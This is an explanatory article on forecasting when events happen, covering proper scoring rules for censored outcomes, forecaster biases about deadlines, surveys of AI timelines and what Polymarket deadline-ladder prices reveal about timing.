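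A safe rule is to select forecasts by their deadline and never by their outcome. Two years into a ten-year ladder, the outcomes at the one-year and two-year deadlines are known for every city, whether or not the city has acted.

### Which survival scores are proper?

Medical data are harder to score because patients leave a study at different times. If a patient leaves after six months without a relapse, nobody knows whether she relapsed within a year. The usual correction leaves her out of the one-year score and gives more weight to the patients whose outcome is known. If only half of the patients would still be under observation at one year, each patient known to be free of relapse at that point counts twice. A patient who relapsed in month three gets a weight based on the share still under observation then.

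These weights assume that leaving the study is unrelated to the patient's prospects. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the usual estimate of the weights can be biased when the two are related. A forecasting platform would have the same problem if it cancelled questions once the event began to look unlikely.

Statisticians disagree about which of the corrected scores are proper. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop focusing on the concordance index, sets a demanding standard that the true distribution must get the best expected score under any pattern of censoring. Rindt and colleagues had earlier applied the same standard and found that the concordance index, the integrated Brier score and a survival version of the CRPS all fail it.

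The survival CRPS can reward false forecasts. When a case is censored, the score stops counting at that date. When the event happens, the score continues to penalize any remaining doubt that it has happened, through all later dates. If every study ends after two years, a forecaster does best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by then. Leaving some probability for later years can only worsen the score, because no events are observed in those years. In one example, the true distribution scored 3.88 and a false one scored 1.65, where lower is better.

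The weighted Brier score fails for a different reason. It is proper if the weights are correct, but researchers usually estimate one set of weights for all patients. If sicker patients leave earlier, a false forecast can score better than the true one, as in another example where the false forecast scored 0.204 and the true one 0.220 (lower is better). The log score with log(1 − πG(t)) for open cases does not use these weights, and Rindt and colleagues prove that it is proper as long as leaving is unrelated to the event among patients with the same characteristics.

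Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, points out that even this proof depends on an assumption. Forecasts usually give probabilities for a limited set of dates, and a patient may leave the study between two of them. Scoring the forecast then requires knowing how much of the remaining probability falls before the next date, which depends on the true distribution. Yanagisawa proves that versions of the log score, the Brier score and two others are proper if that share is correct. More closely spaced dates reduce the problem. A deadline ladder with only March, June and December is coarse, so it is best to score it at a deadline rather than between deadlines.

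In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested the common shortcut of taking the missing share from the forecast itself. They simulated four patterns of censoring and compared the true forecast with four false ones. With the shortcut, the log score ranked the true forecast second under three of the four patterns, and the Brier score ranked it last under one, because a false forecast also changes the rule used to score it. With the correct share, Yanagisawa's scores always ranked the true forecast first.

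Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the weighted Brier score is improper, even with perfect weights, if some people never have the event and some are never censored. This objection would matter more for forecasting. Suppose that half of all cases have had the event by the deadline, a quarter never will, 60% would still be under observation at the deadline and 40% would never be censored. Under their formula, a forecast of 60% then gets the best expected score, although the true probability is 50%.

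The argument seems to depend on how one counts people who neither have the event nor leave. The formula omits their contribution to the average, and restoring it removes the bias. A study with a final date does count these people, because it records them as open on that date. This agrees with Jonkers and colleagues' finding that the weighted Brier score is proper when the weights are right.

In simulations by Zobolas and colleagues, the Brier score at a single late date often failed to separate good models from bad ones, while the log score separated them well. They recommend at least 50 to 100 test cases and suggest computing the integrated Brier score only up to about the 80th percentile of follow-up times.

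Most of the dispute doesn't arise for questions with published deadlines, because everyone knows when observation stops. Jonkers and colleagues recommend cutting off the forecast at the same date as the data, then applying an ordinary proper score. For a city with no ban after two years, this means adding the Brier scores at one and two years, which gives 0.06 for A and 1.28 for B.

### Forecasters who want their score early

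All of these scores assume that the forecaster cares about the result but not about when it arrives. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster who collects the reward as soon as the event happens does best by overstating the chance of an early date.

They derive the best dishonest forecast for the CRPS. If D is the present value of one unit of reward paid when the question resolves, the forecaster should report

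F(t) × (average D if the event happens by t) / (average D over all outcomes)

Early outcomes have a higher D, so the reported probability is never below the honest one. Suppose A divides the value of each payment by 1.1 for every year of delay, and "no ban" pays out at the end of year ten. A's honest probabilities are 9% within one year, 22.5% within two and 90% within ten. The best reports are 13.5%, 32% and 93.6%. Both parts of the forecast change. The occurrence probability rises by 3.6 points, and the share of timing probability in the first two years rises from 25% to 34%.

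The bias reverses if early news can only rule out the event. For example, an impatient forecaster can be expected to report too low a probability that gas stoves will stay legal for ten years. If the event could either happen early or be ruled out early, the direction of the bias depends on which is more likely.

Hoga and Lehmann used Metaculus forecasts as a test because the site awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared forecasts for 775 scheduled events with forecasts for 798 unscheduled events, which could happen early. The forecasts came from 202 people who had predicted many events of both kinds. Hoga and Lehmann balanced the two sets by topic and compared each person's forecasts for one set with the same person's forecasts for the other. The average forecast was about 79% for unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time. For events that happened 30% of the time,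 the average was 36.4% if they were unscheduled and 32.9% if they were scheduled.

The proof is sound, but impatience may not be the main cause of the pattern on Metaculus. To report 79% while believing 70%, a forecaster would have to value points for an early "yes" about 60% more than points at the deadline. Half of the forecasts were for 118 days ahead or less, and a discount rate of 10% a year would lower the value of points by only about 3% over 118 days. People may be more impatient for points than for money, but they may also overestimate how fast things change.

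Hoga and Lehmann argue against such an error of judgement because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Someone who overestimates change would also give forecasts that were too low on those questions, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

They consider four remedies and find drawbacks in each. An organizer could pay more for later results, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. Paying nothing removes the incentive to exaggerate but also the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputations. Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how much each one differs from what the forecaster really believes.

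For most purposes, they prefer to ask about fixed dates and hold back the reward until each date arrives. On a deadline ladder, the reward for the two-year question would arrive at the end of year two even if the ban had come in January of year one. An early "yes" no longer brings an early reward, so honest reporting is again the best policy at every deadline. The ladder gives less detail than a full distribution of dates, and forecasters may still care little about a deadline that is decades away. It also can't delay the public credit for a prediction that comes true early.

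## How well do people separate the two?

A government is less likely to fall within three months than within six. Forecasters who give the same probability for both deadlines have probably judged whether it will fall and ignored when. The Good Judgment Project tested how often this happens. It recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and competed in tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Each year, the project called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them in teams (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

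### The Assad experiment

During the Syrian civil war, the project asked how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall. One randomly chosen group of superforecasters estimated the chance that it would fall within the next three months, and another estimated the chance for the next six. Two groups of ordinary forecasters did the same, and nobody saw both versions of the question.

| | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure under a constant hazard |
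|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column assumes the same risk in each three-month period, so a 60% chance of surviving the first becomes a 36% chance of surviving both. The superforecasters' answers came within 4 points of the figure in that column, while the ordinary forecasters' answers fell 23 points short.

Treated as a single forecast, the ordinary forecasters' answers imply a 98% chance that the regime, if it fell within six months, would fall in the first three. Its chance of falling would drop from 40% in the first three months to under 2% in the next three, if it survived that long. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller drop, from 15% to about 11%.

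A constant hazard is only a rough standard, because the risk to a regime changes. The fighting had reached the capital, and a battle there might have decided the outcome within weeks. Uncertainty about the size of the hazard also lowers the six-month figure. A forecaster might think the regime is equally likely to be brittle, with a 70% chance of falling in any three months, or solid, with a 10% chance. The probability of a fall is then 40% within three months but only 55% within six, because a regime that survives the first three months is probably solid.

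So a forecaster who said 40% for three months could reasonably have said less than 64% for six, but 41% is much harder to defend. A forecaster could reach 41% by believing there was a 39% chance that the regime was certain to fall within three months, and that it was otherwise almost safe. It seems unlikely that many of the volunteers believed this.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted the result for ordinary forecasters. In earlier experiments on "scope insensitivity", people had valued saving 2,000 migratory birds about as much as saving 200,000. Kahneman expected forecasters to weigh the arguments for and against Assad's fall and report the result as a probability, which is easier than working out what those arguments imply for a particular period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give a similar explanation in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables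 in World Politics*. People judge how strongly a regime tends towards some outcome, and a tendency has no time limit. Once they have turned that judgement into a probability for one period, it anchors their answers for longer periods.

The Assad question is an extreme case. On other questions in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, ordinary forecasters adjusted for scope, but not enough. According to a class transcript from Edge (2015), they also had trouble distinguishing Assad's chances of falling within six months from his chances within twelve. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) count sensitivity to scope among the skills that superforecasters acquired through forecasting. But superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests, updated their forecasts more often and always worked in teams, so comparing them with ordinary forecasters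 can't show which of these made the difference.

### Calibration at near and distant deadlines

Most of the evidence on human calibration concerns deadlines less than a year away, where people can do well. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people in the Good Judgment Project made on 344 questions over three years. As information came in, the forecasters grew more confident, and their accuracy rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only 3% on average. Teamwork and about an hour of training together reduced this to 1%.

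People can be this well calibrated and still be insensitive to the deadline. Overconfidence here means being too sure of the answer they favour, whether "yes" or "no". A forecaster who gives 60% to an event with a 50% chance is overconfident, but one who gives 40% to an event with a 30% chance is underconfident, because the favoured answer is "no". If forecasters lean towards "yes" on every question, these errors can cancel out. Each year of the tournament also lasted only about nine months, so the result is weak evidence about deadlines several years away.

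Superforecasters kept more of their accuracy as deadlines moved further away than ordinary forecasters did. Tetlock (2015) reports in *Edge Master Class 2015* that superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead. This comparison measures how well people told events that would happen from those that wouldn't. As with the concordance index, someone can do well on it even if their probabilities are badly calibrated.

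Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied longer periods using 47,548 forecasts that 1,846 hobbyists had recorded on PredictionBook, a website, across 14,033 questions. Events happened less often than the forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow with the time to resolution. Rethink Priorities also fitted a correction for each time range, using half of the data from people with at least 25 forecasts. The last column below shows a 70% forecast after each correction.

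| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Corrected value of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 64% |
| One to three years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 53% |
| Three to five years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 54% |
| Over five years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 49% |

The corrections are rough. When Rethink Priorities tried them on the other half of the data, the forecasts for more than a year ahead still did not look well calibrated.

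The Brier scores improve for forecasts further into the future, even though the bias gets worse. The most likely reason is that people asked different questions about the distant future. They gave fewer high probabilities on those questions, and a low probability earns a good score when the event doesn't happen. The table therefore can't show that any given event is easier to forecast further in advance.

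Rethink Priorities found much the same result on Metaculus, using the site's combined forecast for 798 questions. Forecasts made within a year of resolution were very well calibrated, but earlier ones were too high. One suggested cause is that forecasters neglect how rarely such events happen and hesitate to give a plausible event a low probability when a lot of time is left.

Some of the apparent growth may come from the surprisingly-early bias that Hoga and Lehmann describe, because the analysis groups forecasts by how long the questions took to resolve. Events that happen early are counted in the shorter groups, leaving too few events in the longer ones, so even a perfect forecaster would seem to overestimate distant events. The evidence for a general lean towards "yes" is stronger than the evidence that it grows, since Hoga and Lehmann also found such a lean on Metaculus after removing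 this bias.

Tetlock and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed deadlines. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and other forecasters how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 they could score every answer. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

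Errors grew with the deadline, with the Brier score rising by about 0.002 per additional year on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions. Some of that rise would have occurred even with perfect calibration, because events that happen more often are harder to predict. On the nuclear questions, the event had happened in one of 42 cases after 5 years and in five of 42 after 25. A forecaster who used those frequencies as the probabilities for every country would have scored about 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25. The specialists on nuclear proliferation did much better than this method at 10 and 25 years, so their larger errors don't mean they had lost their skill. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over other forecasters.

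Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, although the underestimate was statistically significant only at five years. The answer scale makes it hard to judge how sensitive individuals were to the deadline. It had steps of 10 percentage points, and forecasters were told to round any chance closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Someone who believed that a country had a 1% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 5 years and a 4% chance within 25 would have answered zero both times. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

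These results don't support a single correction for every forecaster. Forecasts that ignore the deadline should be too high for near dates and too low for distant ones, compared with forecasts that account for it. But on PredictionBook and Metaculus, long-range forecasts looked the worst and seemed too high. Both patterns could be real, because the Assad experiment changed the deadline of one question, while the websites had different questions at different ranges.

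### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of a question can shift the forecast too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's forecast and 17 years away in the second's.

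Those estimates come from curves fitted to many answers, but the gap also appears in the raw data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answer to each question.

| Years from the survey | Fixed years: median probability | Fixed probabilities: chance at the median year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not asked | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | not asked |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
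| 40 | 50% | not asked |
| 50 | not asked | 90% |

The 10% and 50% points both come twice as late when the question fixes the years instead of the probabilities. The survey assigned the two forms of the question at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The pattern also holds for individual occupations. With fixed years, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. With fixed probabilities, about 85% of researchers put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

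The researchers who were given fixed years did take the deadline into account. With a constant hazard, a 10% chance within ten years implies 19% within twenty and 34% within forty, and their median answers rose faster than that. Unlike the people who forecast Assad's fall, each of them answered for three deadlines together. This may have made the deadline harder to overlook, but that is only a guess, because the subject and the people also differed.

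AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same gap in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It adds that nobody knows which form gives more reliable answers. To find out, researchers would have to score both forms on many events with known outcomes. The milestone of machines doing every task is not enough by itself, because the fixed-probabilities form will look better if it comes early and the fixed-years form will look better if it comes late. The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, which would make a better test, though their outcomes are not independent because faster progress in AI would bring many of the dates forward together.

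Doubt about whether the milestone will ever come may account for part of the gap. A researcher who gives it an 80% chance of ever happening cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. A few seem to have entered very large numbers instead, since the median answer for 90% was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Others may have ignored their doubts and given the date they would expect if the milestone were certain to come. That would make the dates on the fixed-probabilities form earlier, but the survey did not test this explanation.

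The analysis of a survey can also hide such doubts. Grace and colleagues fitted each researcher's three answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that approaches 100% over time and so implies that the milestone will eventually happen. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of no milestone in that time from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski attributes the worst of these errors to the fitting method. Using curves that match every answer exactly changes the combined results only slightly, so this flaw matters more for individual forecasts than for the survey's headline dates.

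Changing the description of the milestone had a much larger effect. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could do every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart. One possible reason is that people who answered about occupations had first considered several specific jobs.

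### Dates that assume the event will happen

A survey can avoid some of this confusion by asking about whether and when separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that did so for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked its panel how likely more than half of them were to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then in which year this would happen if it did.

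The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' probability that it happens by their timing distribution gives an approximate overall forecast.

| Deadline | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
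|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. It is easy to report this as an even chance by forgetting that their 2050 answer assumes AGI will be built at some point. The overall chance reaches 50% when the timing probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. These figures are approximate because the median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second. For example, if the experts who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, the average overall chance by 2050 would be higher than the product of the two average answers.

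Readers can easily make this mistake because the institute's own heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". In the same survey, the same panel also gave a date that doesn't assume the event will happen. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours, with 80% success, the median expert gave a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier. That is an overall probability, so the two medians mean different things.

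Dropping the condition is more misleading when the event is less likely. If the panel had given AGI a 30% chance before 2100 and kept the same dates, the chance by 2050 would be 15%, and it would stay below 50% for the rest of the century. A sceptic might even give an earlier conditional date than an enthusiast. Someone who thinks that present methods will either produce AGI by 2035 or never produce it could give AGI a 10% chance and a median date of 2032, and would seem to expect AGI soon if only the date were quoted.

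The same problem affects comparisons between surveys. In the 2023 survey, 2047 was the year by which the combined forecast reached 50% overall, so the comparable date for the panel is about 2057, not 2050. Even those two dates describe different milestones, because the 2023 question covered physical work and the panel's definition leaves most of it out.

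## What do prediction markets know about timing?

A trader on a prediction market can be right that an event will happen and still lose the whole stake by picking the wrong month. Traders therefore have a financial reason to separate whether from when, which survey respondents don't have. Fan and colleagues measured how much information Polymarket prices contain about each, using all 1.24 billion trades on the site from November 2022 to September 2026.

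### From separate contracts to one forecast

In 2026, Polymarket had separate contracts on whether the US would strike Iran by each of 63 deadlines. Fan and colleagues removed the date from each question about geopolitical conflict and grouped the questions whose remaining wording matched. This gave 338 deadline ladders with 1,551 contracts in total. They recorded the prices on every ladder once a day, leaving out contracts that had not traded in the previous three days. On 282 ladders, at least two deadlines had recent prices on the same day at least once, and these ladders supplied 12,573 daily forecasts.

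A contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline, and it was more than two cents cheaper on only 0.6% of the days. Where prices broke this rule, Fan and colleagues used isotonic regression to replace them with the closest set of prices that never falls as the deadline moves later. They treated the resulting prices as cumulative probabilities and assumed a constant hazard between deadlines.

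Read this way, the prices of 0.20, 0.63 and 0.75 for a strike on Iran, one week before it happened, give the following forecast.

| Period | Probability of a strike | Share of timing probability | Implied risk per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 21 to 28 | 20% | 27% | 3.1% |
| March | 43% | 57% | 2.5% |
| April to December | 12% | 16% | 0.14% |
| No strike in 2026 | 25% | | |

Traders evidently thought that a strike would come within weeks or probably not come that year.

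To measure how good such forecasts are, Fan and colleagues scored the whether part against the frequency of similar events and the when part against a constant daily chance. On the Iran ladder, the constant chance would put only 3.1% on a strike by February 28. Traders put 20% there, so on these three prices they beat the constant chance by 2.7 bits on timing. Their price was a good forecast of the strike's date compared with knowing nothing about the date, even though it looks like a failure to foresee the strike.

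### About one eighth concerns the date

Iran was a better case than most. The table gives the average gain over the references, with intervals that account for many ladders being about the same conflict. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed.

| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per daily forecast | 0.25 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Reduction in log loss | 28% (23% to 37%) | 9% (−7% to 26%) |
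| Reduction in squared error | 33% (27% to 42%) | 11% (−4% to 21%) |

Timing makes up 13% of the total gain in bits. The intervals for timing include zero, so prices may have contained no more information about dates than a constant daily chance does. Fan and colleagues also tried a reference based on how fast such events usually happen in other conflicts. Prices beat this reference on timing by more (18%, with an interval from 8% to 26%), because it predicted the dates less well than a constant daily chance did.

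The figure of one eighth depends on how the ladders are built. A timing forecast is scored only if the event happens, which it did for a third of the daily forecasts. For those forecasts alone, the timing gain was 0.11 bits. The figure also depends on the last deadline. If the Iran ladder had ended on March 31, the traders' belief that a strike would come by then and not later in the year would have counted as information about whether a strike would happen rather than when.

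Almost all of the timing information (96%) came from days when the occurrence probability was at least 50%. When it was below 20%, date forecasts based on market prices were less accurate than forecasts that assumed a constant daily chance of the event. So traders had little idea when an event would happen until they already thought it likely.

For 50 of the events, Fan and colleagues also read a single date from the ladder as it stood one day before the event, taking the first deadline with a price of at least 0.5. For eight events, no deadline had reached 0.5. For the other 42, the date was a median of 18 days too late, and it fell within three days of the event for only 11. This method exaggerates the error because the date must be one of the listed deadlines, nearly all of which were later than the event. On February 21 it would have given March 31 for Iran, whereas assuming a constant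 hazard between deadlines puts the 50% point at about March 19.

### One day before the event

Polymarket reported in 2025 that 90.4% of its prices were on the correct side of 0.5 a month ahead. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve "no", so a low price is usually correct even if traders miss most of the events that do happen. Fan and colleagues therefore looked only at events that happened. They found 208 unscheduled ones, such as military strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings, and had an AI agent search the web for the first report of each. For comparison, they used 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates are known in advance.

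One day ahead, 193 of the unscheduled events had a contract trading, and 109 of those contracts (56%) were priced at 0.5 or higher. The share was 43% a week ahead and 78% one minute ahead. For the central banks, it was 98% a week ahead and 100% a day ahead.

Results also varied with the kind of event and the contract's deadline. The median price a day ahead was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, and 0.32 for both strikes and ceasefires. The median price was 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day of the event and 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left.

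A low price just before an event can be a reasonable forecast. On January 30, the Iran contract for February 28 traded near 0.60. If the risk is the same every day, a 60% chance over those 29 days means about 3.1% a day. At that daily risk, the chance with seven days left and no strike would be 20%, which was the price on February 21. One day before the strike, the price was 0.07, while a constant risk would have left between 3% and 6%. The price fell about as fast as it should have if traders' estimate of the daily risk never changed.

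*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) corrects for this kind of decline in other Polymarket contracts with deadlines. For formal regulatory decisions since 2024 that came by the deadline, the median price just before the decision had fallen by 21% of the distance between the opening price and 1. After the correction, the fall was 2%. The correction made almost no difference for regulatory announcements, so something else must have pushed those prices down. The sample is small because only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets met the conditions for a score.

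The comparison with central banks is therefore weak evidence of traders' skill at timing, because the dates are fixed and only the outcome is left to predict. Central banks also often signal their decisions in advance. Contracts that expired before the event happened are better evidence of timing errors. On January 14, traders gave a 78% chance to a strike on Iran by the end of January, but there was no strike by then. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before an event on their ladder, 35 had closed at 0.5 or higher on at least one day.

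### Who profits from dates?

The profit on a trade also splits into a whether part and a when part. Suppose someone pays $0.20 on February 21 for one share that pays $1 if a strike happens by February 28. The whether part is what the trader would earn by holding 0.27 of a December share, bought at $0.75. The when part is the rest of the profit.

| Outcome | Total profit | From whether | From when |
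|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by February 28 | +$0.80 | +$0.07 | +$0.73 |
| Strike later in 2026 | −$0.20 | +$0.07 | −$0.27 |
| No strike in 2026 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0 |

Fan and colleagues applied this split to 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts. Gains and losses from timing added up to $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether the events happened at all, so traders bet heavily on dates despite knowing little about them.

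Among 13,241 accounts with timing results on at least five ladders, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled at timing after allowing for luck. The estimate rises to between 7% and 11% for accounts active on at least ten ladders. Some of this skill lasted. Of the accounts that stood out on the earlier half of the ladders, 22.5% also stood out on the later half, compared with 9% of the others. Among accounts that profited from timing, the top 1% made 80% of the total timing profit.

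Some of these profits may come from inside information. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by buying shares for as little as ten cents in the hours before the strike on Iran. But following such traders wouldn't have helped an outsider much. Fan and colleagues used prices to predict whether an event would happen within three days, and the predictions got slightly worse when they added what each group of accounts had bought in the past day. Skilled accounts also placed standing offers more often than others, so part of their profit may be a reward for letting other people trade quickly.

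### Reading a near-term warning from the whole ladder

If a contract's deadline is more than a week away, its price overstates the chance that the event will happen within a week, even if no other contract has a closer deadline that covers the whole week. The price includes the chance that the event happens after the week ends but before the deadline. Suppose that February had passed without a strike on Iran and traders had learned nothing else. The March 31 contract would then have been worth about 0.54, but the chance of a strike in the first week of March would have been only about 16%.

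Fan and colleagues compared both readings on all 12,573 daily forecasts, of which 3.9% preceded an event within seven days.

| | Nearest suitable contract | Whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were right, at the threshold that catches half of the events | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| Events caught, if 50% or more counts as a warning | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Warnings that were right, if 50% or more counts as a warning | 24.1% | 44.5% |
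| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.033 |

The whole ladder gives fewer false alarms, but a reader who waits for a 50% probability will miss four events in five. The markets provide little near-term information. A forecaster who gave 3.9% every day would have a Brier score of about 0.038, slightly worse than the whole ladder's and much better than the single contract's. A machine-learning model trained on ladders from other conflicts did no better than the simple calculation.

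### Calibration by subject and time to expiry

Reading a ladder means treating each price as a probability. How justified this is depends on the contract's subject and how long it has left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. For each subject and time to expiry on Kalshi, Le estimated a slope that turns prices into better-calibrated probabilities. Raising the odds implied by the price to the power of the slope gives the corrected odds, so a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. For example, a political contract at 70 cents has odds of 7 to 3. With two days to a week left, the slope is 1.83, which gives corrected odds of about 4.7 to 1, or 83%. The table applies the same correction to other cases.

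| What a 70-cent price means | Under 1 hour left | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

These conversions omit a separate correction for any general lean towards "yes" or "no". They are also less precise than they look, because about half of the variation in Le's slopes is noise. The political pattern is the best supported, and it appears on Polymarket too. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a study of 188,509 Polymarket markets, also finds prices too close to 50% in every subject, and more so at longer horizons. The results for two of its horizon bands were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for multiple markets on the same event.

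On PredictionBook, a 70% forecast for an event several years away should have been about 50%. In prediction markets, a 70-cent price with over a month left implies a probability above 70% in all three subjects. The periods and questions differ, but traders, unlike PredictionBook's hobbyists, also have money tied up until the contract pays out.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this cost affects prices. Suppose a contract trades at 80 cents and traders want a 10% return for waiting. They will buy "yes" only if they think the chance is above 88%, but will buy "no", at 20 cents, if they think it is below 78%. More potential buyers of "yes" than of "no" stay away, and the price falls towards 50 cents. Data from 1,787 markets fitted this prediction.

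The effect is easiest to see when the outcome is hardly in doubt. For months in 2025, a "no" contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year sold for about 96 cents. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used contracts like this to estimate the annual return that Polymarket traders require, and got averages between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on the method. Near-certain outcomes look more underpriced the longer a contract has left, and adjusting for the required return removed 48% to 88% of that trend. Gebele and Matthes group contracts by when they actually settled, so part of the trend may instead come from the surprisingly-early bias, which would make "no" look underpriced at long horizons.

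The cost of waiting hardly matters for the Iran ladder. Correcting for it at 4.4% a year might raise the December probability from 0.75 to 0.78 and lower February's share of that probability from 27% to 26%. The cost matters much more for unlikely events. If a contract with a distant deadline trades at four cents only because nobody will tie up money to bet against it, the ladder will make the event look likely to happen late, if it happens at all. This may be one reason why prices were poor predictors of the dates of unlikely events.

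Calibration can also fail in the last minutes of a game. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Prices were well calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes of ice hockey games, however, teams trading between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people who had bet on the losing team were overpaying to limit their losses. Grouping trades by time before the end of the game may also contribute, because a comeback often prolongs a game, so trades made just before the comeback would fall outside the last ten minutes.

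### Limits on what prices can show

Even if traders know something about a date, they may have too little to gain from trading on it. A trader who thinks a three-cent contract is worth four cents can expect to gain only a cent, before fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. On Kalshi, the fee averages a little over one cent per contract. Le finds that fees are too similar across subjects to explain the differences in calibration, but fees could still deter traders from making small corrections to the price.

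Many markets also attract little money. Nechepurenko finds that only 9% of 44,436 resolved Polymarket markets on military and geopolitical subjects reached $50,000 in trading. Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warnings, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out such an effect. Traders' bias towards "yes" also distorts prices. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, finds from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no".

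Prices exist only for questions that someone has chosen to list, often when an event already seems close. For 76 of the 208 unscheduled events, the main contract opened less than a week before the event. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) estimates that half of the events in military and geopolitical markets that resolved "yes" came within 2.9 days of the market opening. That figure leaves out markets where the event didn't happen, so it can't be used to predict how soon a newly listed event will come. Such data are of little use for forecasting a war a year ahead, and of no use for forecasting surprises that nobody thought to list.

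Some dates may be unpredictable to everyone outside a small circle. Fan and colleagues cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that the start of a war is hard to predict because leaders have private information and reasons to bluff. An attacker who wants surprise could change the date if prices began to reveal it. If the planners have not yet chosen a day, a constant daily risk may be the best possible forecast. So when prices contain little information about timing, we can't tell from that alone whether traders missed available clues or had none to find. A forecaster who predicted dates better than the prices did, over many new events, would show that there were clues.

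## How well do language models predict when things happen?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts of real events once the outcomes are known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

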